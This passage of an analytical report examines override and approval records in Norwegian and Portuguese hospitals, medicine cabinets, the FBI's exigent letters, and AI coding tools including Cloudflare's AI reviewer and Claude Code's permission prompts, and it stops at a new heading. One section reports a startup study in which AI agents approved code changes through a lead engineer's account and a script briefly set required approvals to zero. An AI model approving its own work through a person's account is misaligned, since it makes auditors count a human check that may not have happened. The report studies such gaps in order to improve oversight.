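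Norwegian record systems have two kinds of override, and both prompt the user for a reason. "Actualisation" opens the file of a patient whom the user's department isn't currently treating, perhaps because the patient is in another department or has gone home. Emergency access opens a wider range of files, and the rules reserve it for real emergencies.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of one such system and found overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The data came from eight hospitals in Central Norway and covered a single month. In that month:

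- staff used actualisation more than 295,000 times;
- 43% of the 12,258 users did so, about 56 times each on average;
- they opened the records of 54% of the 99,352 patients this way.

(Hystad gives a much lower figure of 54,096 uses. That is 54% of 99,352, so it is probably the number of patients.)

These figures don't give an override rate, because they leave out how often staff opened files in the normal way. Hystad does cite a rate from a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where actualisation accounted for about 15% of all the documents that staff read or wrote. A third of the people who used it most did not consciously choose a reason from the menu. In interviews with 17 heavy users, about half called actualisation irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

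Rostad and Edsberg inferred that the normal access rules did not fit the work. The rules gave access by department, but a patient's diagnosis may change several times, and each change can bring in a new department that needs the history. Staff therefore had to override the rules to follow the patient.

Curiosity could also explain some overrides, but a poor fit between rules and work better explains their volume. In a survey that Hystad cites, 17.6% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers admitted to having read a patient's file at least once without a professional reason, and 26.5% said that missing access had stopped them from doing their work. People who read a file out of curiosity once or twice can't account for 295,000 overrides in a month, unless most of them greatly underreported how often they did it. Any particular override could still have been improper.

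The useful reasons in the log gave Røstad and Edsberg a starting point for better rules. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), added workshops, interviews and observation, and concluded that access should follow the process of care. For example, if a surgeon books a check-up a year ahead, the booking could give whoever does the check-up access to the patient's file.

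Norwegian hospitals later adopted a version of this idea, but it did not remove the pressure to override. Sørlandet Hospital introduced it in 2012, and according to Hystad, the software couldn't match every user's work. Staff found frequent overrides cumbersome, so the hospital gave them wider normal access than it had first wanted. That probably reduced overrides, but only because staff no longer had to give a reason for opening some of the same files. A falling override rate can therefore mean that the rules fit better or that they have become looser, and the company needs to know which before it treats the fall as an improvement.

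### Whether anyone reads the logs

Rostad and Edsberg also concluded that nobody could feasibly audit the Norwegian log for misuse. It was too large, and many of the reasons in it were standard menu entries or uninformative. If a reviewer spent only two minutes on each of the 295,000 overrides, one month's log would take nearly 10,000 hours, or about 65 people working full time. Even a 3% sample would require two people working full time.

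*Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's national audit office (Riksrevisjonen), describes tests in April and May 2014 in four departments at each of four hospital trusts. All four trusts had written procedures for routine log checks, but none carried out systematic checks on its own initiative. The few checks they made mostly followed requests from patients. The auditors thought it would be almost a matter of chance if a trust discovered snooping.

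The reasons in the log had not improved much either. Staff told the auditors that the menu didn't match their work, and the systems accepted any word, or even a single character, as a reason. A reviewer could tell from such an entry who had read the file and when, but not why.

Two further findings show how an override log can undercount:

- **One override could open a file to many people.** At the University Hospital of North Norway, after one employee actualised a file, other staff could open it through normal access for 24 hours. Only the first person had to give a reason.
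- **People still borrowed logins.** At two of the four trusts, staff had used each other's usernames and passwords, although both trusts offered actualisation. An emergency route doesn't end password sharing by itself, though the auditors did not measure whether it reduced it.

The strictest review applied to emergency access, which some hospitals did not use. Hystad reports that under Norway's code of conduct for information security, hospitals should follow up each use as a deviation, but two of the four trusts never used this route. At one of them, St. Olavs Hospital, the auditors found that nurses could open files in both general and psychiatric care through actualisation, so staff had little need for a stricter route. A company with two emergency routes should expect its engineers to prefer the one with less paperwork, and should review both.

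### A warning on genetic reports

Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a defined group of health professionals who work in genetics. At the São João Hospital Centre in Porto, the ethics commission and the board decided who belonged to the group. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences. They could turn back, or choose a reason and continue.

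*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) compared the log before and after the change. The last row of the table is derived from the paper's counts.

| | Before the warning (18 months) | With the warning (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports opened by the authorised group | 159 | 567 |
| Reports opened by other users | 842 | 3,071 |
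| Attempts by other users who turned back | No warning to turn back from | 2,537 |
| Other users' share of all reports opened | 84.1% | 84.4% |

The override rate with the warning in place was 84.4% by the definition used here. The hospital had authorised only a small share of the actual readers.

Other users turned back in 45% of their attempts. Ferreira and colleagues count these as accesses that the hospital prevented, which probably overstates the number prevented. If a doctor closes the warning, then tries again a minute later and continues, the log shows one failed attempt and one override, even though the doctor read the report. Ferreira and colleagues suspected this was happening, because the three heaviest users of the override also turned back very often.

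The effect is harder to judge because the number of genetic reports at the hospital grew from 2,875 in the first period to 7,774 in the second. Relative to the number of reports, users outside the authorised group opened about 45% fewer a month once the warning was in place, but members of the group, who never saw the warning, opened about 46% fewer. The comparison is rough because the stock of reports grew within each period and the group's membership may have changed. Still, the log contains little evidence that the warning changed who read the reports.

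Users cited urgency in 40% of the 3,071 overrides and chose the menu entry "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" in 27%. In the other 33%, they had to type their own reason, and about half of these (525) said that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Doctors who order a test normally need the result, so these overrides suggest that the authorised group was too small or that the law fitted the work badly. Some of the typed-reason fields were blank, although the system was supposed to require an entry.

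Three people made 394 of the overrides, or 13%. Each of them settled on one reason and kept to it for four years:

| User | Overrides, 2009–2010 | Overrides, 2011–2012 | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 90 | Urgent need |
| B | 67 | 64 | Belongs, or should belong, to the authorised group |
| C | 73 | 53 | Ordered the patient's test |

User B made the same claim 131 times. If it was true, the hospital should have added User B to the group after the first few overrides, and if it was false, someone should have told them to stop. Apparently neither happened. Under the rule suggested earlier, a third override for the same reason would have forced a decision within weeks.

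### Telling justified overrides from misuse

A log can show how often people override and whether a few people account for much of it, but not whether user A's cases were urgent. A specialist who treats the sickest patients could leave the same records as someone snooping who has learned which menu entry causes no trouble.

One response is to look for people who behave differently from their colleagues. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) tried this on a log of overrides from the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital. The researchers divided users into groups, profiled each user and group, and measured how far each user differed from their peers. The profiles were histograms, or charts of how often each value occurs. One might show that most of a nurse's overrides fall between midnight and six. Experts at the hospital found the charts easy to understand and useful for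 investigating suspicious behaviour.

The experts' approval suggests that reviewers could use the method, but it doesn't show how many of the unusual users had done anything wrong. The method compares users with their colleagues, so its results also depend on how those colleagues behave. In Porto it might have picked out users A, B and C, who may each have had a good reason. In Central Norway, where the average person who overrode did so 56 times a month, a snoop who overrode that often would have looked normal. The comparison works best once the organisation has fixed the rules that force everybody to override.

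A more direct check is to compare the stated reason with a record that the user doesn't control. If a doctor in Porto wrote "I ordered the test", a program could look for the order, but it would have no specific record to look for if the doctor wrote "I have an urgent need". A hospital could keep the menu of reasons short and tie each one to a record, such as an order, an appointment or an admission to the emergency department. Instead of facing an unmanageable log, reviewers could then ask about the overrides without a match. A missing match wouldn't prove misuse, because a doctor may be helping a colleague informally.

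Override logs don't record the harm done when people don't get access. Some of the attempts abandoned at the warning in Porto may have come from curious staff who changed their minds. Others may have come from doctors who needed the report but gave up, and perhaps made a decision without it. The log records both as turning back. In nearly all cases the user closed the browser, and in only 7% did they press the button to decline, so the hospital got no explanation. Asking a sample of these users the next day what they had needed would take little effort and might show where the warning did harm.

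### Medicine cabinets

Overriding one of the dispensing cabinets mentioned earlier resembles bypassing an approval gate more closely than opening a patient file does, because it removes another person's check before a step that may be impossible to undo. (A later section describes a death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that followed such an override.)

Several causes of needless overrides lie outside the cabinet. The studies covered in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* mention conflicting procedures and too little training. They also suggest that habitual overriding can start with late prescriptions. If a doctor asks for a drug aloud and enters the order half an hour later, the pharmacist has no order to verify when the nurse needs the drug, so the nurse overrides. A hospital could remove this cause by getting doctors to enter orders promptly,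 but not by reprimanding the nurse.

The same review describes a proposal to grant override access by indication, the medical reason for giving a drug. The nurse would give the indication, and the hospital could use the answers to learn why nurses override and to fix technical faults that force them to. At the database company, Amir would choose "disk above 95%" instead of "urgent" as his reason, and a monthly count might show that most overrides came from one undersized disk.

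Hospitals can also shorten the list of drugs that nurses may take by override. The number of overrides will then almost certainly fall, so it is a poor measure of success. Suppose nurses on a ward take 10,000 doses in a month, 600 of them by override, and 400 of those 600 are one common painkiller. If the hospital removes the painkiller from the list, the override rate drops from 6% to 2%. The lower rate doesn't show whether a pharmacist now checks those 400 doses in good time, whether they arrive an hour late, or whether nurses fetch them from another ward's cabinet.

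To find out, the hospital would have to measure how long patients wait for the drug and how often nurses get it some other way, before and after the change. It would also have to count the errors pharmacists catch in orders that previously went unchecked. If they catch none in several thousand doses, the painkiller could probably go back on the list. The company faces the same choice when it decides which actions an override can apply to, so it should record delays as well as overrides.

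### Double checks on the ward

Wards that require two nurses to check a medicine usually have both sign for it. The chart then resembles the log of a satisfied quorum, with genuine signatures from two different people. The signatures don't show whether the second nurse worked out the dose from the prescription or agreed with the first nurse's answer after hearing it.

The larger trial in the last section tested separate checks, which its nurses thought impractical on a busy ward. If they are right, many pairs of signatures record a weaker kind of check, and a hospital that reports nearly complete double-checking may be doing very few of the separate checks that work.

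Observers on the ward can see what the signatures leave out, although nurses may check more carefully while being watched. It takes less work to change the record so that each nurse enters their calculated dose before seeing the other's. Two matching entries would be better evidence of two checks than two signatures, provided the nurses hadn't already discussed the answer. An approval gate can similarly have Amir and Beth separately name the backup that will remain after the deletion.

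Even a perfect record of who checked each dose wouldn't easily show whether double checks reduce errors, because hospitals require them mainly for dangerous or complicated medicines, where mistakes are more likely. Suppose that nurses make errors in 5% of high-risk doses when one nurse checks and 4% when two check. Ordinary doses are checked by one nurse and have errors 2% of the time. If all high-risk doses are double-checked, the error rate is 4% for double-checked doses and 2% for single-checked ones. Double-checking then appears to double the error rate, even though it cuts errors in high-risk doses by a fifth.

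A fair comparison needs the same kinds of medicine in both groups, or random assignment as in the trial. The company's comparison would be unfair in the same way if it compared deletions that needed two approvals with routine ones that needed one. More of the two-approval deletions would probably go wrong, because the company requires two approvals for the dangerous ones.

### From reading a file to approving an action

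Approval gates need not produce as many overrides as the hospital systems did. Norwegian staff overrode access rules 295,000 times in a month because they constantly open files in clinical work and the rules blocked them automatically. The database company has perhaps 50 urgent deletions a year, and two people can review every override in a few hours. It therefore doesn't have the volume of overrides that was the main reason Norwegian hospitals couldn't audit their logs. A company would have that problem if it gated thousands of routine agent actions a week and let engineers override each one, which is another reason to gate only the actions that need it.

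The harm is different too. When a nurse reads the wrong file, the patient loses some privacy, but the next doctor can still use the file. If Amir deletes the wrong backup, everyone who depended on it loses it. Hospitals can reasonably allow access when in doubt, because a delay may be fatal and most unnecessary access does limited damage. If there is doubt about a permanent deletion, the company should usually refuse it. An override rate of 15% may therefore be tolerable for reading files but alarming for deleting backups.

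The causes of overuse in hospitals apply to the company better than the rates do. In Porto the list of authorised people apparently left out many of those who needed the reports, and an approval roster can go out of date in the same way when engineers change teams. Nurses and engineers alike give useless reasons when the menu options don't fit their work. Written procedures for checking logs did not lead to systematic checks at any of the four Norwegian trusts. The company could adopt the same procedures and get the same result, unless a named person has time to do the reviews and a manager notices when they don't happen.

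## Approval and override records from software teams

Software teams' records fit the database company's situation better than hospital logs do. These teams' approval gates hold changes to live systems, and AI agents now make many of the requests. The logging is automatic, so it captures approvals and overrides that people might forget or prefer not to mention.

### Overrides of Cloudflare's AI reviewer

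Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a gate that an AI operates and people can override. When an engineer opens a merge request, up to seven AI reviewers check it for different kinds of problem, such as security flaws or slow code. A coordinating model removes duplicates and false alarms, then decides whether to block the merge. One critical finding is enough to block it, but Cloudflare deliberately leans towards approval, so a single warning is not.

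Cloudflare's AI review system approves a merge request if a human reviewer comments "break glass", whatever the AI found. Cloudflare built this override for urgent fixes, and it also covers outages at the AI model providers. From 10 March to 9 April 2026, engineers used it 288 times across 48,095 merge requests, or 0.6%.

Because the system forces an approval, an overridden request ends up with the same label as one that passed. Cloudflare distinguishes the two by checking for the override comment before the review starts and recording it in telemetry, the usage data that software sends automatically. However, to avoid delaying engineers, Cloudflare's tracking program stops trying to send a message after two seconds and discards messages when more than 50 are waiting. If override records go through the same program, some could be lost during an outage, when engineers are most likely to need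 the override.

The 0.6% override rate is low partly because most merge requests probably gave nobody a reason to override. It would be better to divide the overrides by the number of requests the AI blocked, but Cloudflare doesn't report that number. The table shows how much this changes the rate, assuming every override followed a block.

| If the AI blocked | Blocked requests | Share of blocks that people overrode |
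|---|---|---|
| 1% of merge requests | 481 | 60% |
| 5% | 2,405 | 12% |
| 15% | 7,214 | 4% |

An override rate of 60% would mean that engineers ignore the gate more often than they obey it, while a rate of 4% would mean that they nearly always fix the problem or give up on the change.

There are some clues to the true number. The AI reviewers rated 7,425 findings as critical that month, but one request can have several, and the system repeats unfixed findings each time it reviews a new version. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* gives later figures covering about four months. The reviewer flagged close to 230,000 breaches of the company's engineering standards and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them. That is about 4,000 a month, far more than 288. But this figure counts breaches, not merge requests, and leaves out blocks for other reasons, so dividing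 one figure by the other wouldn't give a reliable rate.

Developers can also reply "won't fix" or "acknowledged" to a finding, and the AI reviewer then treats it as resolved. Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happens or whether it works for critical findings. If it does work for those, some developers may be clearing blocks without writing "break glass", and the 0.6% figure would not include them.

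The total also doesn't show who used the override or why. The 288 uses could be spread across 5,169 code repositories, or half could come from one team whose code the AI keeps misreading. Some engineers may have overruled a false alarm, while others may have released a real flaw because a fix couldn't wait. Cloudflare would have to read the requests to tell these cases apart. At 15 minutes each, all 288 would take 72 hours, which a company of its size could manage. Cloudflare says the 0.6% is the metric it is proudest of, and a company with a worse figure might not have published it.

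### Two explanations for a 97% approval rate

In Claude Code, the user decides whether to approve the agent's requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This could be because most requests are safe or because most users aren't looking at them, and the approval rate doesn't show which.

Suppose a share $d$ of prompts are dangerous, users refuse a share $c$ of those, and they also refuse a share $f$ of the safe ones. The overall refusal rate is

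$$dc + (1-d)f$$

Very different users can produce the same 3%. Here are two invented groups, each answering 10,000 prompts of which 300 are dangerous:

| | Dangerous prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Overall refusal rate | Dangerous prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 90% | 0.3% | 3% | 30 |
| Users who refuse at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 291 |

The second group lets through nearly ten times as many dangerous commands with the same approval rate.

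Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. This shows that users are willing to refuse when the question seems worth their attention. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the approach, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that users approve commands without reading them.

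Grading a random sample of real prompts, with the users' decisions hidden from the graders, would give better evidence. If users refused most of the dangerous prompts and few of the safe ones, they were paying attention. The response times and harmless test prompts suggested earlier would also help. Test prompts in users' own projects would measure $c$ directly and show whether users are more careful there than Anthropic's 1,053 testers were in an artificial environment.

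### Rules that approve commands in advance

Users can also write rules that stop Claude Code from asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands in Bash, a program that runs typed commands. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run nearly any command without asking.

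A standing rule is the opposite of action binding because it covers actions that nobody has thought of yet, even when it looks narrow, as a rule about Python can. Suppose Amir's agent asks to run a short Python program that measures free disk space. He approves it and, tired of being asked, allows all Python commands from then on. The next program might delete copy A without prompting him. If the agent runs 60 Python programs a day, his decision covers 15,000 of them over 250 working days.

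Some users turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands. Anthropic has called the command-line option that disables all prompts unsafe in most situations. Commands that run without a prompt don't count towards the 97% approval rate, which covers only the decisions users still make. A team could therefore write more rules every month while its approval rate stayed the same.

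These choices can be reasonable. A developer working in an isolated test environment may have nothing worth protecting, and a rule that allows only one harmless command removes a distraction. But a rule can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces approval prompts with Anthropic's classifier, suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. It keeps narrower rules in force, and the broad ones apply again when the user switches to another mode.

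Anthropic says the automatic check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, one of its customers. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for manual approval. Cloudflare's account has no comparable figure, though Gusto's doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

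### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, examining only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged and that came from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for how serious the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

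Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have reserved it for safer projects. Anthropic doesn't say whether the manual group includes users with broad standing rules. If it does, some of the harm in that group may have come from commands that nobody saw.

Looking only at flagged sessions creates another problem, because the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. The example below is invented except for the two percentages of flagged sessions, which match Anthropic's results.

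| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Auto mode looks much safer among flagged sessions but slightly worse overall. This could happen if the safety systems often flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous command and prevented any harm. There is no evidence that they did, and the bias could equally be in the other direction. Auto mode also lets Claude work longer without stopping, so each session may have more chances to go wrong. That would make the 2.4% more impressive.

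A staged rollout could have settled much of this. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it could have switched a random half of accounts first and graded a random sample of all sessions in both halves. It would have had to count people in their original group even if they changed the setting, because those who switch back probably differ from those who don't. Ideally, outside reviewers would have chosen and graded the sample.

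### Reviewers' load as AI writes more code

Reviewers can also become less careful when they have too many changes to approve. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Total pull requests eventually grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

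The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table shows the resulting counts for every 1,000 pull requests in the earlier period and the corresponding 3,100 in the later period.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 390 | about 650 |
| Approval without a comment | 500 | about 1,460 |
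| None | 110 | about 990 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but approvals without comment nearly tripled, and the number of changes that no human reviewed grew ninefold. The company filled much of the gap with AI reviewers, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval isn't always careless. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The lost reviews may still have been useful, since developers don't reverse changes over flaws that nobody has found yet. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, which makes these findings more independent than Cloudflare's or Anthropic's, but they describe only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

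In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most survey respondents said that AI had increased the number of pull requests, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Interviewees in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational, thought that directing reviewers' attention could free them for the important questions. According to the programmer Simon Willison, people on Anthropic's Claude Code team still review critical changes by hand but rely increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

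### Missing reviews and bypassed reviews

Software often reaches users without a second person checking it, as it did before AI agents became common. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, examined the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public collections. Only 9.0% of the packages had full code review for every update studied.

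Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that in projects with both AI and human pull requests, 28.9% of the AI ones had no review, compared with 34.5% of the human ones. Overall, 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no review, but many were in projects with no human pull requests to compare them with. Most of the reviewed AI pull requests had reviews only from other AI agents, so a count of reviews is a poor measure of human oversight.

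Whether a change gets reviewed may depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI projects up to mid-2026. About 80% of changes made without AI were reviewed, and the rate for changes made with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who merge hundreds of changes a quarter, the rate fell below 30%. A few very productive people can therefore account for much of a project's unreviewed code.

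None of these studies shows how often people bypass a required review, because many public projects don't require one. Activity logs also don't always show who decided to merge a change. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests involving AI agents and found that human accounts carried out nearly all the merges. When software carried out the merge, the logs identified the program but not who had made the decision.

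### Approvals that agents submit for people

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a team that had both a required review and unusually detailed records. Manji studied his own team at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, where he is the technical lead. The team's rule required someone other than a change's author to approve it. Manji's AI agents worked through his GitHub account, which could approve changes, merge them and alter the rule.

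From 28 September to 2 October 2026, 17 of the 57 merges into protected branches had no prior approval, an override rate of 30%. Most happened under a recorded emergency. Someone approved 13 of the 17 afterwards, but the other four were never approved. In one case, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the rule ten seconds later. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rule, and the company's plan didn't give Manji access to the full audit log, so he had to reconstruct what happened from his change log and saved transcripts of the agents' work.

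The team left the rule on from 3 October. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges into the main branch had a valid approval, excluding routine bot updates, which Manji counted separately. The override rate, as usually measured, fell from 30% to zero. But for 71 of those merges (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the code also had markers showing that an agent had helped write it.

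Manji made the decision himself on some of these 71 changes and an agent passed it on, while on others he left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which was which. Both kinds appear on GitHub as an approval by the technical lead, so an auditor would see two people involved in each change when there may have been only one.

The engineers' own approvals raise a milder version of the problem. One engineer said that AI agents read the changes and drafted the reviews before the engineer checked the findings and decided. The same engineer approved two changes "with one precondition". GitHub has no conditional approval, so both counted as full approvals, and both changes were merged before anyone had met the condition. An approver who has a condition should refuse approval until someone meets it.

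Action binding worked as intended on protected branches, but it created extra work. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed after review. In 29 of these cases, the only change was an update from the main branch. One engineer described the effort of approving unchanged work again as "close to zero". That is reasonable when nothing has changed, but it also gives people practice in approving without looking. A gate could reduce these repeat approvals by keeping an approval when a program can prove that the change under review and everything it depends on are the same.

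Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and letting only people change the rule. EP-QUORUM's check of who is using an approver's device would also stop an agent from approving a deletion through Amir's account. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account.

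## Cases in which the exception or the quorum failed

Organisations rarely publish accounts of emergency overrides that worked, and investigators write about those that failed. Well-documented cases can therefore show how an exception or a quorum fails, but not how often.

### The FBI's exigent letters

When the FBI wants someone's telephone records in a terrorism or espionage investigation, it can send the phone company a national security letter, which needs approval within the FBI but not from a judge. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, only the Director or certain senior officials may sign the letter, and they must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation. In the early 2000s, FBI policy also required a memorandum giving the reasons and a supervisor's approval, and guidance recommended a lawyer's review.

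The law already had an emergency exception that let a phone company hand over records voluntarily if it reasonably believed that someone faced immediate danger of death or serious injury. The company had to form that belief itself, so the exception required a second organisation's judgment before the agent could get the records.

From March 2003, the FBI's Communications Analysis Unit used another exception, which was not in the law. It sent "exigent letters" requesting records immediately, citing urgent circumstances, and in nearly all of them it stated that subpoenas were already with the US Attorney's Office. In most cases nobody had requested a subpoena, according to the *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010).

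The count of letters depends on the report. The Inspector General's first report, in 2007, gave 739 letters about roughly 3,000 phone numbers, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) recalls. The 2010 investigation examined the practice in much more detail and found at least 722 letters from the unit, about more than 2,000 different numbers. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General breaks the 722 down by year:

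| Year | Exigent letters from the unit |
|---|---|
| 2003 (from March) | 70 |
| 2004 | 323 |
| 2005 | 294 |
| 2006 (to November) | 35 |

Fifteen supervisory agents signed 706 of these letters, and three of them signed nearly half the total. None of the signers was authorized to sign a national security letter.

The meaning of "emergency" soon widened. The unit's first permanent chief told investigators that the letters were for fast-moving events that needed immediate attention, not only for threats to life. Some agents counted any request from a senior FBI official as an emergency. Nobody had to write down what the emergency was, no supervisor reviewed the letters, and the unit didn't have to keep copies. One agent described the letters as the "business process" he found when he arrived.

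The phone companies did little to check the requests. Employees of three companies worked in the unit's office, attended its meetings and used FBI e-mail accounts. They often drafted the letters for agents to sign, and one employee made a desktop icon that produced them. Some agents signed only after they had received the records. The law relied on the phone companies to judge whether there was an emergency, but their employees were filling in the FBI's claim that there was one.

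One employee objected on his second day, in September 2004, when he refused a letter and asked for a national security letter first. His supervisor told him to comply and get the paperwork later. In October 2006 he began to insist that FBI staff certify a danger of death or serious injury before he released anything, but by then the practice was nearly over, and his certification appears on only 13 letters.

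Fine found that staff also asked for records without even an exigent letter, by e-mail, by phone, in person and on sticky notes, for at least 3,500 phone numbers. A senior counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to having a cash machine in the living room. These requests left few records, so nobody can calculate an override rate for the unit. The fall to 35 letters in 2006 is also hard to interpret, because agents may have made fewer urgent requests or stopped writing letters for them.

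Agents were supposed to send proper legal demands afterwards, but they fell behind. In an FBI training video from 2004, an agent who already has some records asks a colleague for a national security letter "to cover the books". In 2006 officials signed 11 "blanket" letters to cover records that the FBI already had, in some cases for more than three years, and did not disclose this in any of them. In this report's terms, the FBI was trying to approve overrides after the fact. The law doesn't allow retroactive letters, so they could not make the earlier requests lawful.

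The FBI harmed people's privacy by obtaining their records. Only 77 of the 722 letters specified a range of dates, so the FBI often received records covering far longer than it needed. In one letter, the FBI sought the records of reporters at *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, although the agent who signed it didn't recall anyone telling him there was an emergency. The FBI eventually purged the records for nearly 20% of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

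Some of the emergencies were real. The FBI later argued that the legal exception might have justified its requests, but the officials who knew the letters best said they had not been using it. Without records of the circumstances, neither the FBI nor the Inspector General could reliably tell which requests had been made in genuine emergencies.

The missing safeguard was a log of every letter, reviewed by someone outside the unit who could stop the practice. Three supervisory agents, who together signed 114 letters, said they had raised concerns with the unit's chief and that he told them to continue, though he didn't recall this. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and later told the unit to change the wording, but let it keep using the letters. The FBI ended the practice only after the Inspector General's first report. It then trained staff in the legal emergency procedure and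 moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices.

### The medicine cabinet at Vanderbilt

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, nurses normally found a prescribed drug under the patient's name in a computerised cabinet. On 26 December 2017, an elderly patient with bleeding in the brain went to radiology for a scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. Radiology staff asked a nurse from the neurological intensive care unit to give it because radiology's own nurses couldn't monitor her.

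According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the nurse couldn't find Versed under the patient's name, so she used the cabinet's override. While talking to a trainee about another task, she typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

Nobody was monitoring the patient as she waited for the scan, and her heart stopped. Staff resuscitated her, but too late to prevent brain death, according to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. She died early the next morning.

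The doctor had approved one exact drug, but the override skipped the pharmacist's check and also let the nurse search among drugs that nobody had ordered for this patient. It was as if Amir and Beth had approved deleting copy A and the emergency route had then offered every backup whose name began with the same two letters. An override tied to the doctor's order would have offered no drug except Versed.

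It's less clear whether overrides had become routine at Vanderbilt. *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, concludes from a federal report on the death that such an error "could happen anywhere", because hospitals often have the same weaknesses. That judgment is about hospitals in general and doesn't show how often Vanderbilt's nurses used overrides.

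The more direct evidence is testimony. The nurse told the Tennessee Board of Nursing in 2021 that overrides were part of everyday work at the hospital. At her trial the following year, a Vanderbilt medication-safety officer said that the hospital had technical problems with its cabinets in 2017 but resolved them weeks before the death. Both witnesses had an interest in how others saw the override. Both could be right, because nurses who get used to overriding during a technical fault can keep doing it after the fault is fixed. The best test would be to compare the number of overrides before and after the repair.

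Prosecutors treated the death mainly as the nurse's failure and charged her with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

After an unannounced inspection of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in November 2018, federal regulators threatened to end its Medicare agreement on 9 December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. They accepted the hospital's plan of correction on 29 November. In that plan, *Vanderbilt Corrective Plan*, the hospital states that it does not admit the alleged facts. Miller (2018), in *All Eyes are on Vanderbilt University Medical Center*, wrote that the regulators' findings gave the hospital many opportunities to improve,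 but that its official statement made him doubt it would take them.

ISMP opposed the prosecution and called for changes to the system. The best argument for this view is that punishing one nurse doesn't fix the cabinet that the next nurse will use. Prosecution may also discourage staff from reporting mistakes, which a hospital needs to know about. The opposing argument is that a weak system doesn't excuse a nurse from reading the label on a drug before injecting it. The two arguments concern different causes of the death. The nurse gave the patient the wrong drug, and the design of the cabinet and the lack of monitoring allowed that one mistake to kill her.

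Several safeguards could have prevented the harm. Requiring a third letter in the search would have separated "VER" from "VEC". The hospital could also have required a second person to check any paralysing drug that a nurse took by override. The check would need to be quick, because doctors sometimes need these drugs urgently to put a patient on a ventilator. Someone watching the patient might also have noticed in time that she had stopped breathing.

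### Ronin's fifth signature

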